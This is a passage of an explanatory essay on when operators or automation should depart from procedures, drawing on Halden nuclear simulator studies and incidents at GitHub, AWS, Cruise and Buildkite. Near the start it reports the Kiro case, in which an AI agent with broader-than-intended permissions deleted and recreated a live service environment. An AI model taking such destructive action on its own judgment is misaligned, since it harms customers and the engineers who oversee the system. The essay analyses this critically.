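The best-known case of an agent using its discretion badly happened at Amazon. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud, went down in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let the AI agent Kiro make changes to the system. Kiro decided it was best to delete and recreate the environment the service ran in. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and that the result was foreseeable.

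Amazon disputed this account the same day. It blamed user error, in the form of a misconfigured access role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. According to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon stressed that the event affected one service in one region and brought no customer inquiries. It still added safeguards, including a requirement that a colleague review access to live systems before anyone receives it.

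The two accounts are compatible. The misconfigured role explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have deleted it too. Deleting and recreating an environment is often a sensible repair in cloud computing, where engineers can rebuild a test system from a stored description in minutes, but it is drastic for a service that customers are using. Neither account shows whether an engineer would have made the same choice, which is the question that matters for discretion.

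Kiro had an ability that nobody meant to give it. The simulator crew had the opposite problem when they hesitated to turn off the heaters, but the same hesitation would have been useful before Kiro deleted a live service.

Several organisations that use agents in incidents now let them investigate freely but not change anything. The Amazon team that runs Kiro gives its investigating agent read-only access to its cloud accounts. In one case, the agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and an engineer decided what to do. *SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a similar agent for databases, which learned its methods from more than 1,300 past incidents and also runs read-only queries. The agents in LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* also write corrections, but only as proposed code changes.

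Beth Adele Long, who works with Allspaw at the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs, defends the read-only rule in an interview in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026). She argues that any access powerful enough to be useful is probably also dangerous, and that responders already have enough to untangle without a strange decision made at machine speed. The rule keeps most of the benefit that Palcuie described, but it gives up the main advantage of an agent over a runbook in a fast failure, because the repair has to wait for a person.

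### What an agent's discretion lacks

Like a human operator, an AI agent with discretion can take actions that no procedure contains. It can also be right for the wrong reasons, or fix on an early explanation and ignore evidence against it, as the operators at Three Mile Island did with the water level in the pressurizer.

One thing agents lack is information. Palcuie points out that Claude doesn't know a system's history, such as why nobody tested the backup database. Engineers remember such things but seldom write them down, and they also hear things in corridors and on the phone. An organisation can close part of this gap by recording more. The Kiro team has written 107 playbooks for its agent, and it stores each correction an engineer makes so that every later session begins with it. Storing corrections works for mistakes the agent has already made, as does adding a step to a runbook.

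Independent judgments are harder to provide. If two engineers each misread a certain kind of failure one time in five, and their errors are unrelated, both will misread it only once in 25. Two copies of one model that see the same graph may well make the same mistake, so asking the second copy adds little. A misleading pattern could also lead to the same wrong repair at every company that uses the model. Amazon's Kiro team asks models from three different providers its most uncertain questions and treats disagreement as a reason to collect more evidence. That should help if the providers' models make different mistakes.

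An agent may also fail to recognise when it needs help. AI Operator calls a person when it cannot find the cause, but this rule does not catch an agent that has settled on the wrong cause. The SREGym agents that blamed the application for a failing disk would have gone ahead under this rule. Engineers make the same mistake, but they type commands slowly enough for a colleague to object, while an agent may have finished by then.

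These weaknesses matter less if somebody can reverse the agent's mistakes. The earlier decision model favoured discretion much more strongly when operators could undo their actions, but reversal does not yet seem dependable for agents. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined 128 public reports of people using recovery functions, such as undo and resume, after an AI agent had crashed or done damage. Only 19 reports described a full recovery, and only one of the 15 involving rollback did. The true recovery rate is probably higher, because people are more likely to write about an undo function that failed than one that worked. Most of the products were also coding agents rather than agents built to repair live systems. Even so, an organisation should test whether an agent's actions can be reversed before relying on reversibility to let it act alone.

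## How well people improvise when the procedure runs out

Simulator studies avoid the selection problem in accident reports because researchers can give many crews the same emergency and count both failed and successful deviations. Much of the evidence comes from Halden, where Massaiu reviewed three studies with 14, 5 and 6 nuclear control-room crews.

### A burst tube without a radiation alarm

The 14 crews in the first study, all from one Swedish plant, faced an ordinary and a harder version of each of two accidents. One accident was a burst tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water leak out of the reactor system. In the ordinary version, radiation alarms went off almost immediately. All 14 crews switched to the procedure for a burst tube when they reached the step that checks for radiation, and 13 isolated the damaged generator within the 20-minute limit.

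The harder version imitated the accident at Palo Verde. A main steam line broke at nearly the same time as the tube, the valves on the steam lines closed automatically, and the remaining radiation readings on that side of the plant failed. Most crews therefore found nothing at the radiation check, and the procedure gave them no reason to switch. But the water level in one steam generator was rising faster than in the other two. One crew shut off the feedwater to that generator and still could not explain the level. The most likely explanation was that water was coming in from the reactor through a burst tube.

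Nine of the 14 crews switched to the burst-tube procedure on that reasoning, without meeting the written condition for it. The other five found a condition that allowed the switch, such as a separate instruction about the water level.

Massaiu reports that in the harder versions of the two accidents, the crews that made their own decisions mostly met the time limits, while those that followed the procedures exactly mostly missed them. For the burst tube alone, the difference was small. Five of the nine crews that departed from the procedure isolated the generator within the 25-minute limit, compared with two of the other five. The slowest crew, which switched only after it had a radiation reading, took 45 minutes.

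The limits reflected how quickly the plant's trainers expected a crew to act to keep the damaged generator from overfilling and releasing more radioactivity. A crew could miss a limit without damaging the core, so people who defend strict compliance as slower but safe can accept this result. The study is better evidence that trained operators can recognise when a procedure doesn't account for something than that recognising it prevents core damage.

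It also offers some reassurance that crews don't depart from procedures needlessly, since the same 14 crews all switched at the prescribed step when the radiation alarms worked. However, they practised the ordinary burst-tube scenario about twice a year, so the procedure was easy to trust in that case. Their plant also gave them something like a defined right to depart from procedures, because a reactor operator could do so with the shift supervisor's approval.

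The nine departures from procedure surprised many of the specialists who had tried to predict the crews' behavior, because they had assumed strict compliance. Some people in the industry put the result down to a relaxed Swedish attitude to procedures, so the next study used American crews, who have a reputation for following procedures strictly.

### A leak that the procedures could not stop

Five crews from three US plants each faced three emergencies, designed so that a crew following the procedures literally would miss important tasks. In one, tubes had burst in two steam generators, and crews that followed the procedures literally isolated only one generator. In another, cooling water was leaking from the reactor system at a point that no action in the emergency procedures could isolate.

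Massaiu lists 13 steps crews took against this leak that went beyond their procedures, such as sending someone to look at the pipes, studying plant diagrams and trying again to close valves. Three crews took 11 or 12 of them, but the other two took hardly any. One of those two was the crew that had searched its procedures for permission to switch off the heaters. The other came from the same plant as two of the most active crews, so the difference cannot be due only to plant policy. Massaiu does not say whether any crew stopped the leak, so the list measures only initiative.

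The third emergency was a total loss of water to the steam generators, which normally carry away the reactor's heat. The crews had to cool the reactor by pumping water straight into it with the emergency pumps. The table shows the results alongside each crew's activity during the leak.

| Crew | Extra checks and actions during the leak (of 13) | Minutes cooling with the emergency pumps | Problems from the accumulators | Excessive cooling that threatened the reactor vessel |
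|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 57 | No | No |
| 2 | 11 | 96 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 3 | 137 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 118 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 11 | 73 | No | No |

The two strict crews, 3 and 4, relied on the emergency pumps for an average of about 128 minutes, compared with 75 for the others. They were also the only crews to cool the reactor so much that they put the vessel at risk. Across the three emergencies, the strict crews had more avoidable releases of radioactivity, more delays and smaller safety margins, and they were not consistently faster at the main tasks.

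Some of the harm came from small events the researchers had not planned. In the emergency with two damaged generators, the procedure required crews to send staff to measure radiation on the sampling lines. The staff then phoned the control room and asked it to open the sampling valves. One crew decided to wait until it met the written condition for opening them, then forgot the request. It never opened the valves, so it lost a chance to correct its diagnosis.

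The pattern is striking, but it comes from only five crews. If strictness made no difference, there would still be a one in ten chance that the two strict crews had the two longest times. The strictness of crews 3 and 4 may also have been a result of their struggling rather than its cause. Massaiu notes that less proficient crews often follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them.

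### How often deviations help

The third study is the most useful for measuring success, because the researchers counted every deviation and judged its effect on the plant's safety. Six crews from the same Swedish plant ran four emergencies similar to those in the American study. In the preliminary results, about 60% of their deviations helped. *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024), a later review of computerised procedures, gives 67%, citing the final report.

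Between three and four deviations in ten therefore did not help, even though the crews were trained professionals working in a team. Neither paper separates harmful deviations from those that made no difference, so a wasted phone call and a wrongly closed valve would both count as unhelpful. Only harmful errors like the closed valve are a reason to forbid deviations.

The earlier decision model used an assumed success rate of 60% for departures from a procedure that does not fit. A rate of 67% would lower the model's threshold for allowing discretion from 12.5% of incidents to about 10%.

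However, the Halden percentages do not measure quite the same thing. They cover all deviations, including extra checks and steps taken early, which are probably easier to get right than a new repair, so they make discretion look better than it is. The model also applied a heavy penalty to every failed departure, which makes discretion look worse than it is, since some of the unhelpful deviations at Halden may have done no harm.

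A more serious limit is that the researchers chose emergencies in which following the procedure would cause trouble. Deviating is more likely to help then than in an ordinary incident, where the written step is usually right. The 60% or 67% is therefore a reasonable guide to what happens when a procedure runs out, but not to what would happen if operators always felt free to deviate.

### What successful crews had in common

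In the third study, crews tended to get higher overall performance ratings from the experts when a larger share of their deviations succeeded, though the correlation was only medium. The number of deviations a crew made had no correlation with its rating.

Massaiu attributes the failures to gaps in engineering knowledge. Some operators did not know enough about how heat and pressure would behave in an unusual accident to predict the effects of their own actions. Training may contribute to these gaps. Simulator sessions tend to cover about the first hour after a fault, when the procedures are still detailed, but crews need their own judgement more in the later hours. The sessions also seldom include several overlapping faults or unreliable instruments. If this explanation is right, it supports Dekker's view that more freedom requires better training.

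In an older and larger study, *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) looked more closely at how crews reason. They analysed 38 runs by crews at two nuclear plants, with up to 11 crews in each of four emergencies. Each emergency involved something the procedures did not fully cover. In one, a procedure contained relevant guidance, but crews could not always reach it by following the written links from the procedure they were in.

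In another emergency, the crews lost the water supply to the steam generators and then restored it. As instructed, they returned to their earlier procedure. This required them to start the emergency injection system because the reactor pressure was low, but doing so would have cut off the water supply again. Most crews recognised the problem and did not carry out the step. They typically discussed it as a group, checked for signs of a leak and got the supervisor's approval.

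Refusing the step was sensible, but two of the crews misunderstood why the pressure was low. They thought their own cooling of the plant had caused it, when a relief valve on the pressurizer was leaking, much as at Three Mile Island. The two possible causes looked alike, and the crews had little experience with the unusual cooling method they were using. In each of the four emergencies, at least one crew, or roughly one in ten, had trouble finding the source of the problem and dealing with it.

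Crews can also fail to use the discretion they have. In a related emergency, a written caution allowed them to start the injection system if conditions "degraded". Most crews did not realise that this left the decision to them. Most let conditions worsen to a limit that had more explicit instructions, and few showed signs of weighing the advantages and disadvantages of acting earlier.

In the two emergencies that involved leaks outside the main cooling system, crews had to search for the leak while working towards the procedure for cooling the plant. Six crews split into one group that searched and another that continued through the procedure, and they reached the cooling procedure in an average of 33 minutes. Ten crews alternated between the two jobs and took an average of 52 minutes, a statistically significant difference. This suggests that crews can improvise without abandoning the procedure,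 at least when they have enough people to do both. But Roth and colleagues did not assign the crews to these methods, so the crews that divided the work may already have been better organised.

Dividing the work is safe only if people keep telling each other what they find. In one crew, an operator knew that a tank had ruptured but did not tell the supervisor, and the crew found the leak late. Colleagues also corrected wrong explanations. When a crew replaced an implausible first explanation of one of the leaks with a better one, the better one came from a different person. An engineer working alone at three in the morning, as in the bookshop example, has no colleague to correct a wrong explanation.

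### Does strict training make people worse at improvising?

None of these studies can show whether strict compliance causes poor improvisation, because the researchers did not assign crews to strict compliance. Takahashi, Karikawa and colleagues (2019) did assign people to it in a Japanese experiment, *Experimental Study on the Effect of a Procedure Under Unexpected Situations*. They randomly divided university students into two groups and had them run a simulated power grid, balancing supply and demand with wind power, solar power, a battery and a fuel cell. The grid blacked out if the voltage stayed too far from its target for more than 12 seconds.

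Both groups received a manual explaining how the grid worked. One group also received step-by-step procedures and strict instructions to follow them, and during training an experimenter warned anyone who strayed. Each student then ran the grid for 15 simulated days. Six days were normal, five had faults the students had practised, and four had new faults that the procedures could not solve. Twenty students in each group completed the experiment.

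The students with procedures had significantly more blackouts when the faults were new. They also reported more time pressure, probably because they tried the procedure first and had too little time left when it failed. With familiar faults they had fewer blackouts, although the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.081). Their voltage control also varied less from student to student in normal operation and with familiar faults. But the students without procedures kept the voltage closer to its target in every situation, because they did not wait for it to cross a written threshold before acting.

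This experiment is the best evidence that training people to follow steps can weaken their response to surprises, since random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was more able to begin with. It is less certain that the result applies to professionals, because the students had at most about three hours of preparation, while a reactor operator has years to learn how the plant works. The experiment also gave the same group both the procedures and the order to obey them. A third group with the procedures and permission to depart from them would have shown whether the order caused the weaker response. It would also have been the closest match to the rules that give operators a defined right to depart from procedure.

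Long experience can have a similar effect to strict instructions, according to Bergström, Dahlström and colleagues (2009) in *Rule- and Role-Retreat*. They observed groups of five to seven people acting as officers of a badly maintained passenger ship in a simulated North Atlantic storm. Three groups were student pilots, who knew little about ships, three were maritime students and three were experienced seafarers. Each group did the simulation twice, with emergency management training in between.

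| Participants | First voyage | Second voyage |
|---|---|---|
| Student pilots | Most groups lost the ship and saved hardly any passengers | All lost the ship but saved most of the people on board |
| Maritime students | Most groups lost the ship and most of the people on board | Saved the ship and its passengers |
| Experienced seafarers | Moderately successful | Only slightly better than before |

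The maritime students knew enough about ships to invent workable solutions. When the steering failed, one group used an anchor to manoeuvre the ship. The seafarers relied on procedures from their working lives, some of which did not fit the simulation. During a fire, one captain ordered the crew to their muster stations, the assembly points for an emergency, and then discovered that the simulated ship had none. The group kept asking about them and complained to the organisers instead of choosing somewhere else to assemble. A group of students had noticed before any emergency that there were no muster stations and planned another way to evacuate.

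The seafarers also kept to a strict hierarchy. In one large fire, the captain was in charge of both firefighting and evacuation but could manage only one properly. One group received a bomb threat while investigating a possible leak. It had enough people to handle both, but it left the leak until it had dealt with the threat.

The study illustrates how experts get stuck, but it is weak evidence of how often they do, and it doesn't show that experience makes people worse in emergencies. The seafarers did relatively well on the first voyage, and the maritime students overtook them only after training. The simulation also left out things that every real ship has, which penalised people who expected to find them. There were only three groups of each kind, and the results depended partly on how the organisers responded to the participants. Bergström and colleagues therefore regarded the number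 of lives saved as a less reliable measure and relied mainly on their own observations of teamwork. One of them was Dekker, whose account of procedures as resources for action was already well known.

### Procedures on a screen

In newer control rooms, a computer may display the procedure, check the plant readings for each step and track the crew's place. This software can affect how easily people deviate from the procedure, even when it carries out no repairs.

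Software can discourage operators from deviating from a procedure without forbidding it. Fernandes and colleagues describe a system in four French reactors that selects the emergency procedure based on the state of the plant. During an incident at the Civaux 1 reactor in May 1998, the operators decided to take actions that the current procedure did not require, and they lost time because they had to work outside the system. Operators of these reactors also showed signs of relying on the system too much, since they tended to accept its recommendations when in doubt.

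A computerised procedure system that gives wrong indications can hide the need to improvise, because an operator who believes that a step's conditions hold has no reason to depart from that step. Taylor and colleagues made such a system give wrong indications in a 2018 simulator study, which Fernandes and colleagues review. The operators always double-checked the steps themselves but still missed some of the errors. Errors were especially hard to spot when the display wrongly showed what the operators expected to see.

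In another experiment, Bisio and Bloch (2023) tested software that could run most of a routine procedure by itself and adapt to minor disturbances. Operators liked having it run long sequences, but they tended to take back control of the critical ones. They also liked that when a disturbance interfered with the procedure, it stopped and showed them what it had detected. This was a small exploratory study of normal operation, so it is better evidence of what operators want than of what works in an emergency.

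### The missing comparison with automation

None of these studies compared people with a program carrying out the same emergency procedures on its own. The strict crews are not a good substitute for one, because they were slow partly from having to read, discuss and telephone, which a program would not need to do.

In the harder version of the burst tube, a program would also have found no radiation at the first check. But the procedures contained other checks, based on the water level, that led to the right steps. A program that went through the procedures in seconds might have reached one of these checks before any crew worked out the answer. Speed would not have helped with the leak that no written action could isolate. The value of human improvisation depends on whether the procedure is slow to reach the answer or does not contain it, and the existing studies mix the two cases.

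A fair test would give the same emergencies to three groups: crews ordered to comply, crews allowed to deviate, and a program that runs the written steps. Researchers would assign the crews at random, so that weak crews were not concentrated in the group ordered to comply. The emergencies would have to include some that the procedure handles well and some in which the right step looks wrong, as running the emergency pumps did at Three Mile Island. Otherwise the test would measure the benefits of deviating but miss most of the harm. Experts who did not know which group they were judging would rate the final state of the plant.

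The main obstacle is finding enough crews. Half of the 14 Swedish crews isolated the burst tube in time. Suppose that strict crews matched that 50% and that permission to deviate raised it to 80%. Researchers would need about 78 crews, 39 in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting even this large improvement at the 5% significance level. The three Halden studies had 25 in total. However, Roth and colleagues obtained their 38 runs from only two plants by adding emergencies to the operators' regular retraining, so a few more plants could provide enough crews without a new laboratory.

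## What automated recovery does in cases it was not built for

No experiment has compared crews with an automated program, so most of the evidence about automation comes from incidents. At GitHub, AWS and the robotaxi company Cruise, a program kept running instead of halting when a failure occurred that it was not designed to handle. All three companies published enough detail to identify which assumption had failed.

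### GitHub's 43-second disconnection

GitHub stores comments, login details and everything else except its users' code in groups of MySQL databases. In 2018 each group had one primary and several standbys, called replicas. A program called Orchestrator handled failover.

Several copies of Orchestrator ran in different places and chose a leader by majority vote, so a copy in a data centre that had lost contact with the others could not become leader. If the primary was in that data centre, the leader outside it would appoint a new primary. GitHub (2018) described this design in June 2018 and put the total interruption at 10 to 13 seconds in most cases.

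GitHub's main East Coast data centre lost its connection to the company's East Coast network hub at 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, while failing optical equipment was being replaced. The copies of Orchestrator on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud formed a majority and began promoting West Coast databases. The connection came back after 43 seconds, and GitHub's applications immediately started sending their changes to the West Coast.

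According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis*, Orchestrator "behaved as configured". Whoever configured it had assumed that the applications could work with a primary on either coast. East Coast applications could not, because most of their database calls now had to cross the country and back. If a page makes 30 calls in a row, they take 0.03 seconds in total at one millisecond each, but 1.8 seconds at 60 milliseconds each.

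The failover was also unnecessary. GitHub's monitoring systems began sending alerts at 22:54, when the connection was already back. If Orchestrator had needed an engineer's approval, the delay alone would probably have prevented the failover.

### Why the engineers could not switch back

Neither the East Coast nor the West Coast databases had a complete copy of the data. The old East Coast primaries held a few seconds of changes that had never reached the West Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest groups, and the West Coast databases had meanwhile accepted changes that the East Coast lacked. The obvious remedy, making the East Coast databases primary again, would not by itself have produced a complete copy.

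The bookshop had the same problem with the orders left on its old primary. Suppose the East Coast database assigned the number 5,001 to one user's comment just before the switch. The West Coast database never received that comment and assigned 5,001 to another user's. Copying either database over the other would delete one of the comments, and combining them would mean renumbering one comment and correcting every link to it.

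GitHub had warned in its June description that applications in an isolated data centre could keep writing to the primary there, and that the two sides' data might conflict once the network returned. Engineers were working on a way to shut down the isolated primary from inside that data centre, but still expected a short overlap. As with the stuck valve at Three Mile Island, people inside the organisation knew of the weakness before it caused serious trouble.

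By 23:02 the engineers had found that the list of active databases included only West Coast servers. Five minutes later they locked the tool for releasing software to prevent further changes. By the time they settled on a plan, the West Coast servers held more than 30 minutes of new user data, which switching back would have put at risk. So they kept those servers as the primary databases, even though this made GitHub unusable for many people. They also paused building users' websites and delivering webhooks, the automatic messages sent to other companies' software about events on GitHub.

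GitHub's design restored service within seconds, at the risk of losing some changes in a failover away from a whole data centre. The engineers instead accepted a long disruption to protect the data, which GitHub called its highest priority. A programmer could have built that priority into Orchestrator, but nobody had, and the conflict became visible only when people had to choose between restoring service quickly and protecting the data.

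The engineers planned to restore the East Coast databases from backups, let them catch up with the West Coast, and then switch back to them. GitHub tested its restoration procedure every day but had never rebuilt a whole group of databases with it. Moving and loading several terabytes took hours. The primaries were back on the East Coast at 11:12 the next morning, but dozens of replicas were still hours behind, and they fell further behind as people in Europe and America started work. Engineers added more servers to spread the load.

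That left a backlog of more than five million webhook events and 80,000 website builds. While clearing it, the system dropped about 200,000 events because they had passed an internal age limit that suited normal operation but not a long pause. The engineers paused processing, raised the limit and resumed. The disruption lasted 24 hours and 11 minutes. GitHub reported that it had lost no user data, though staff were still reconciling the stranded changes by hand.

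### A check that went out of date at AWS

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS sells to customers and uses to run many of its other services. Programs find it through DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of servers. AWS adds and loses servers constantly, so it updates the DNS entries automatically. A program called the Planner writes successive plans, each listing which servers to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans.

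An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this check failed in the Northern Virginia region late on 19 October 2025:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, began applying it and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans. A second Enactor picked one up and quickly applied it to every address.
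3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor, having finished, deleted all plans much older than its own. One of them was the plan that the slow Enactor had just put into use.
5. DynamoDB's main address now led to no servers at all, and the deletion left the records in a state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan.

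The designers assumed that a plan that was new when the job started would still be new when the Enactor applied it. This is nearly always true, because the job is normally quick. If the Enactor had repeated the check as part of each change, it would not have installed the old plan.

AWS ran three Enactors to make the system more reliable. Having several protects the system against losing one, but it also made this conflict between two of them possible. AWS did not say what slowed the first Enactor, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* pointed out, so outsiders cannot tell how often the conditions for the accident arise.

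The Enactors stopped only after the deletion, which left the damage in place. GitHub's load balancers, which direct traffic to the right database, handle a similar problem better. If somebody deletes the primary's entry from their list of addresses, the load balancers keep using the last known primary. So a fixed program can respond safely to a strange input, provided its designers allowed for that kind of input.

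AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to trace the outage to the DNS entries. The outage had also broken some of their tools, which they repaired by 1:15 a.m. They restored the DNS information by 2:25 a.m. and later switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until they could fix the defect.

### The failure with no recovery procedure

The outage then spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. For every physical server, a management program holds a lease, a temporary record that it must keep renewing. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage, and EC2 could not start new virtual servers on machines without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew an enormous number of leases and got stuck.

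A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a program can stay busy without making progress. Suppose it has 12,000 leases to renew, handles ten a second in order, and each attempt expires after five minutes. It renews the first 3,000 in time. The other 9,000 attempts expire, and the program adds 9,000 new ones to the end of the queue. It then spends 15 minutes working through the expired attempts, and by the time it finishes, the new ones have expired too, so it never renews another lease.

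AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers tried several remedies. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the program, which emptied the machines' queues. In the example, a program that starts with an empty queue and takes 3,000 leases at a time finishes in 20 minutes. At AWS, all the leases were restored by 5:28 a.m., about three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

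This is good evidence for operator discretion, because engineers found a repair that was not in any procedure and worked carefully enough to avoid making things worse. It is weaker evidence that recovery will always need engineers, because limiting the work and restarting the machines are simple steps that AWS can write down for next time. The company also said it would start testing this kind of recovery.

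Next, the automatic health checks began to cause trouble. EC2 was starting virtual servers again, but another backlog delayed their network settings. The health checks tested the new servers before those settings arrived and recorded failures, although the servers were sound. Load balancers removed servers and put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the checking system, which fell behind and triggered an automatic failover that took more working capacity out of service.

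Removing healthy servers can turn a false alarm into a real overload. If ten servers each run at 80% of capacity and the checks wrongly remove three, the other seven face 114% of the load they can carry. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 the engineers disabled the automatic failover, which brought the healthy servers back and ended the extra connection errors. They turned it on again at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered. (AWS is also adding a limit on how much capacity this failover can remove.)

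The engineers overrode the automated failover by disabling it. This worked because they knew that most of the "failed" servers were fine, which the health checks could not detect. But it took them more than two and a half hours.

Two other AWS services failed that night in ways their automated recovery did not cover. The Support Center, where customers report problems, moved to another region as designed. It could bypass an account-data system that failed to respond, but that system returned invalid data instead, so the bypass never started and customers could not open support cases. Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. EC2 could not supply the replacements, so some Redshift customers' systems were stuck partway through the repair until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October.

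### The robotaxi that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her too, ran over her and stopped, then started moving again with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation, which includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The timeline below combines that investigation with details from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a safety engineer's study of the same material.

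| Seconds after the car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| within 5 | Cruise's remote staff connect to the car and see it already pulling over |
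| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The software's response to a collision depended partly on where the impact was. For a frontal impact with a person, it would have made an emergency stop. For an impact it classified as a side impact, it looked for a place to stop at the edge of the road, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. This is sensible after a scrape, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard.

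Two pieces of information were wrong. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The car's map also mislabelled the edge of the lane. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the software rejected that location and looked for another.

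Exponent found no broken sensor and no software fault that could have contributed. The software had trouble recognising the woman as a pedestrian, but this made no difference because after a collision it treated any unidentified object as a person. The designers had therefore chosen a cautious default for what the car had hit, but not for where that person was now. A side camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them.

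The car stopped only because its wheel speeds didn't match, which the software treated as a loss of driving ability. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The safeguard was meant for mechanical trouble, but it happened to limit an injury that the collision software had made worse.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for the remote staff before moving. They connected within five seconds, so a short wait would have done almost no harm, and they could see and hear enough to realise that the car had hit a pedestrian. Koopman suspects that the design was partly a response to public criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. That seems right for most drivers, though Exponent did not measure how often drivers do this, and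 the human driver who had hit the woman moments earlier fled the scene.

A bystander called the emergency services, and when they arrived they asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors also called. The company had a written playbook for serious incidents, but at least one employee told the investigators that staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive". Many of them concentrated on news coverage instead, and the company's incident team apparently did not learn about the dragging until the early hours of the next morning. Koopman considers departing from the playbook a mistake, so the case also counts against unplanned human discretion.

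Koopman advises reading the investigation as the most favourable account Cruise could give. But the findings about the car's second movement are damaging to Cruise, so there is little reason to think the company invented them.

### Repairs that feed the fault

At AWS, each expired renewal added another renewal to the queue, and each removal of a healthy server put more load on the rest. In both cases, the automatic response used up a resource that was already scarce. The same thing happened in a more recent incident, with automation that adds capacity.

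Buildkite runs a service that builds and tests its customers' software. Its applications run in containers, small packages of software that an autoscaler starts or stops as demand changes. The containers share a set of servers running Redis, a fast data store, and each server accepts at most 65,000 connections. Buildkite had recently moved to a larger number of smaller containers, which increased the number of connections, and was already using around 60–80% of the limit (Buildkite, 2026).

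At 18:43 UTC on 9 September 2026, connections to one Redis server began to fail, and requests slowed down. The autoscaler responded as though there were too few containers and doubled their number within a minute. Every new container opened its own connections to Redis. Several Redis servers reached their limit, requests slowed further, and the autoscaler added more containers. By 18:50 it had reached its maximum, about five times the original number of containers.

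Once growth ended, the autoscaler could start removing containers, and by 19:10 the errors had stopped. At 20:02 a routine software release briefly added containers and set off the same cycle. The error rate for the most affected service reached 24.7%, compared with 11.2% in the first episode. Buildkite's engineers increased connection capacity by a third, paused further releases and made the autoscaler slower to react.

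This kind of response becomes dangerous when each round of slowed requests causes a larger one. Suppose a disturbance slows 100 requests, the containers added in response slow another 100g, those lead to another 100g², and so on. If g is below 1, the total is 100/(1 − g), which is 200 when g is 0.5. If g is 1.2, the successive rounds are 100, 120, 144 and 173, and they keep growing until the autoscaler reaches a limit or somebody intervenes.

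The value of g depends on how many spare connections Redis has. When there are plenty, adding containers speeds up requests and g is negative, but near the connection limit, adding containers slows requests down. The rule can therefore work well on hundreds of busy days and do harm on the next, so its past record is a poor guide to what it will do when a shared resource runs out.

### The same error in every copy

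In the recall that followed the San Francisco accident, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, recorded that 950 vehicles had the affected software versions. Any of them could have pulled over in the same circumstances. AWS likewise switched off its DNS automation worldwide, although only one region had failed, because the defect was not specific to that region.

Suppose one driver in 100 dangerously misunderstands what to do after a collision. In a company with 950 drivers, about ten will have this misunderstanding, and almost certainly not zero or 950. If 950 cars instead run the same software, and there is a one in 100 chance that it contains the same error, probably none of the cars are affected, but there is a one in 100 chance that all of them are. The average is 9.5 in both cases, but the software concentrates the risk, so the company can have a long clean record until one unusual event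 reveals that its whole fleet is unsafe.

Google stresses that this uniformity also lets one correction reach every car. But the correction usually comes after the first accident, and until then no car behaves differently enough to reveal the problem.

### The missing count of successes

These incidents don't show that automated recovery usually does harm, because companies write long reports about failures that customers notice and almost nothing about failovers that customers never see. GitHub mentioned in June 2018 that its earlier system had carried out successful failovers that "went well under the radar", but gave no number. AWS's Enactors must also have applied many plans without trouble.

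*Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) reports a statistic with the same gap. Nash searched more than 10,000 reports in the VOID, a public collection of software incident reports, found 459 that seemed to involve automation, and analysed 189 of them. People had to intervene in 75% of those 189.

That figure covers only failures that became incidents. Suppose 1,000 faults occur in a year and automation repairs 900 of them. The other 100 become public incidents, and people have to intervene in 75 of those, or 7.5% of all faults. If 100,000 faults occurred and the same 100 became incidents, people would be needed for 0.075%. Nash would report 75% in both cases. The search terms may also have favoured bad outcomes, since one was "retry storm", the kind of overload that AWS's lease system suffered.

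Cruise described the accident as its first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. That figure helps measure how often its cars hit people, but not how safely they behaved afterwards. To measure that, one would divide by the number of times a car hit something and then pulled over, which must be far smaller.

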